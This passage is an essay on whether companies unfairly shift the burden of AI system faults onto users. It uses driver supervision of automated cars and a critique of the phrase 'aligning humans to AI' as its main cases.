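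The driver is the hardest case because paying attention is part of driving. It is fair to expect drivers to keep their eyes on the road, and to hold them responsible when they choose not to. It isn't fair to make their attention the main protection for everyone else, given what Bainbridge knew about attention in 1983. A carmaker should limit where the system works, check that the driver is watching, and take the system away from people who repeatedly fail the check. If drivers still can't supervise it safely, the company shouldn't sell it in that form. According to Elish, Google similarly decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver, and changed the direction of its car program.

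### Whether "aligning humans to AI" makes the burden seem normal

AI alignment began as a demand on developers. One objection to Shen and colleagues' phrase "aligning humans to AI" is that it lets a company describe any mismatch as partly the user's job to fix. People who struggle with a product may then seem to need training even when the fault is in the product.

One reply is that "aligning humans to AI" is only half of the researchers' framework, and the other half is still aligning AI to humans. The human half includes criticism and is meant to give people more power over AI systems. It also covers people who are affected by AI without using it, as Benavides and Angulo were. On this view, ignoring how people change would not protect them, because they will change anyway and researchers who treat human values as fixed won't notice.

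This is a good defense of the research, but it doesn't stop a company from adopting only the convenient part. Adapting is much easier to teach and measure than criticizing, and a company has little reason to train its customers to complain. The European Union's AI literacy duty at least applies to organizations rather than individual users, though organizations could meet it with a course that teaches only how to use the product.

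Shen and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on users' satisfaction. When comparing possible goals for AI, they note that people's preferences adapt to circumstances, which makes them an unreliable guide to what people want or deserve. Someone who has spent years speaking unnaturally to a voice assistant may no longer consider this a burden.

A practical test is what happens after users learn to recognize a fault. If they can report it and the developer changes the system, their understanding has given them some control. If the developer only adds the fault to the user guide, the objection holds for that product.
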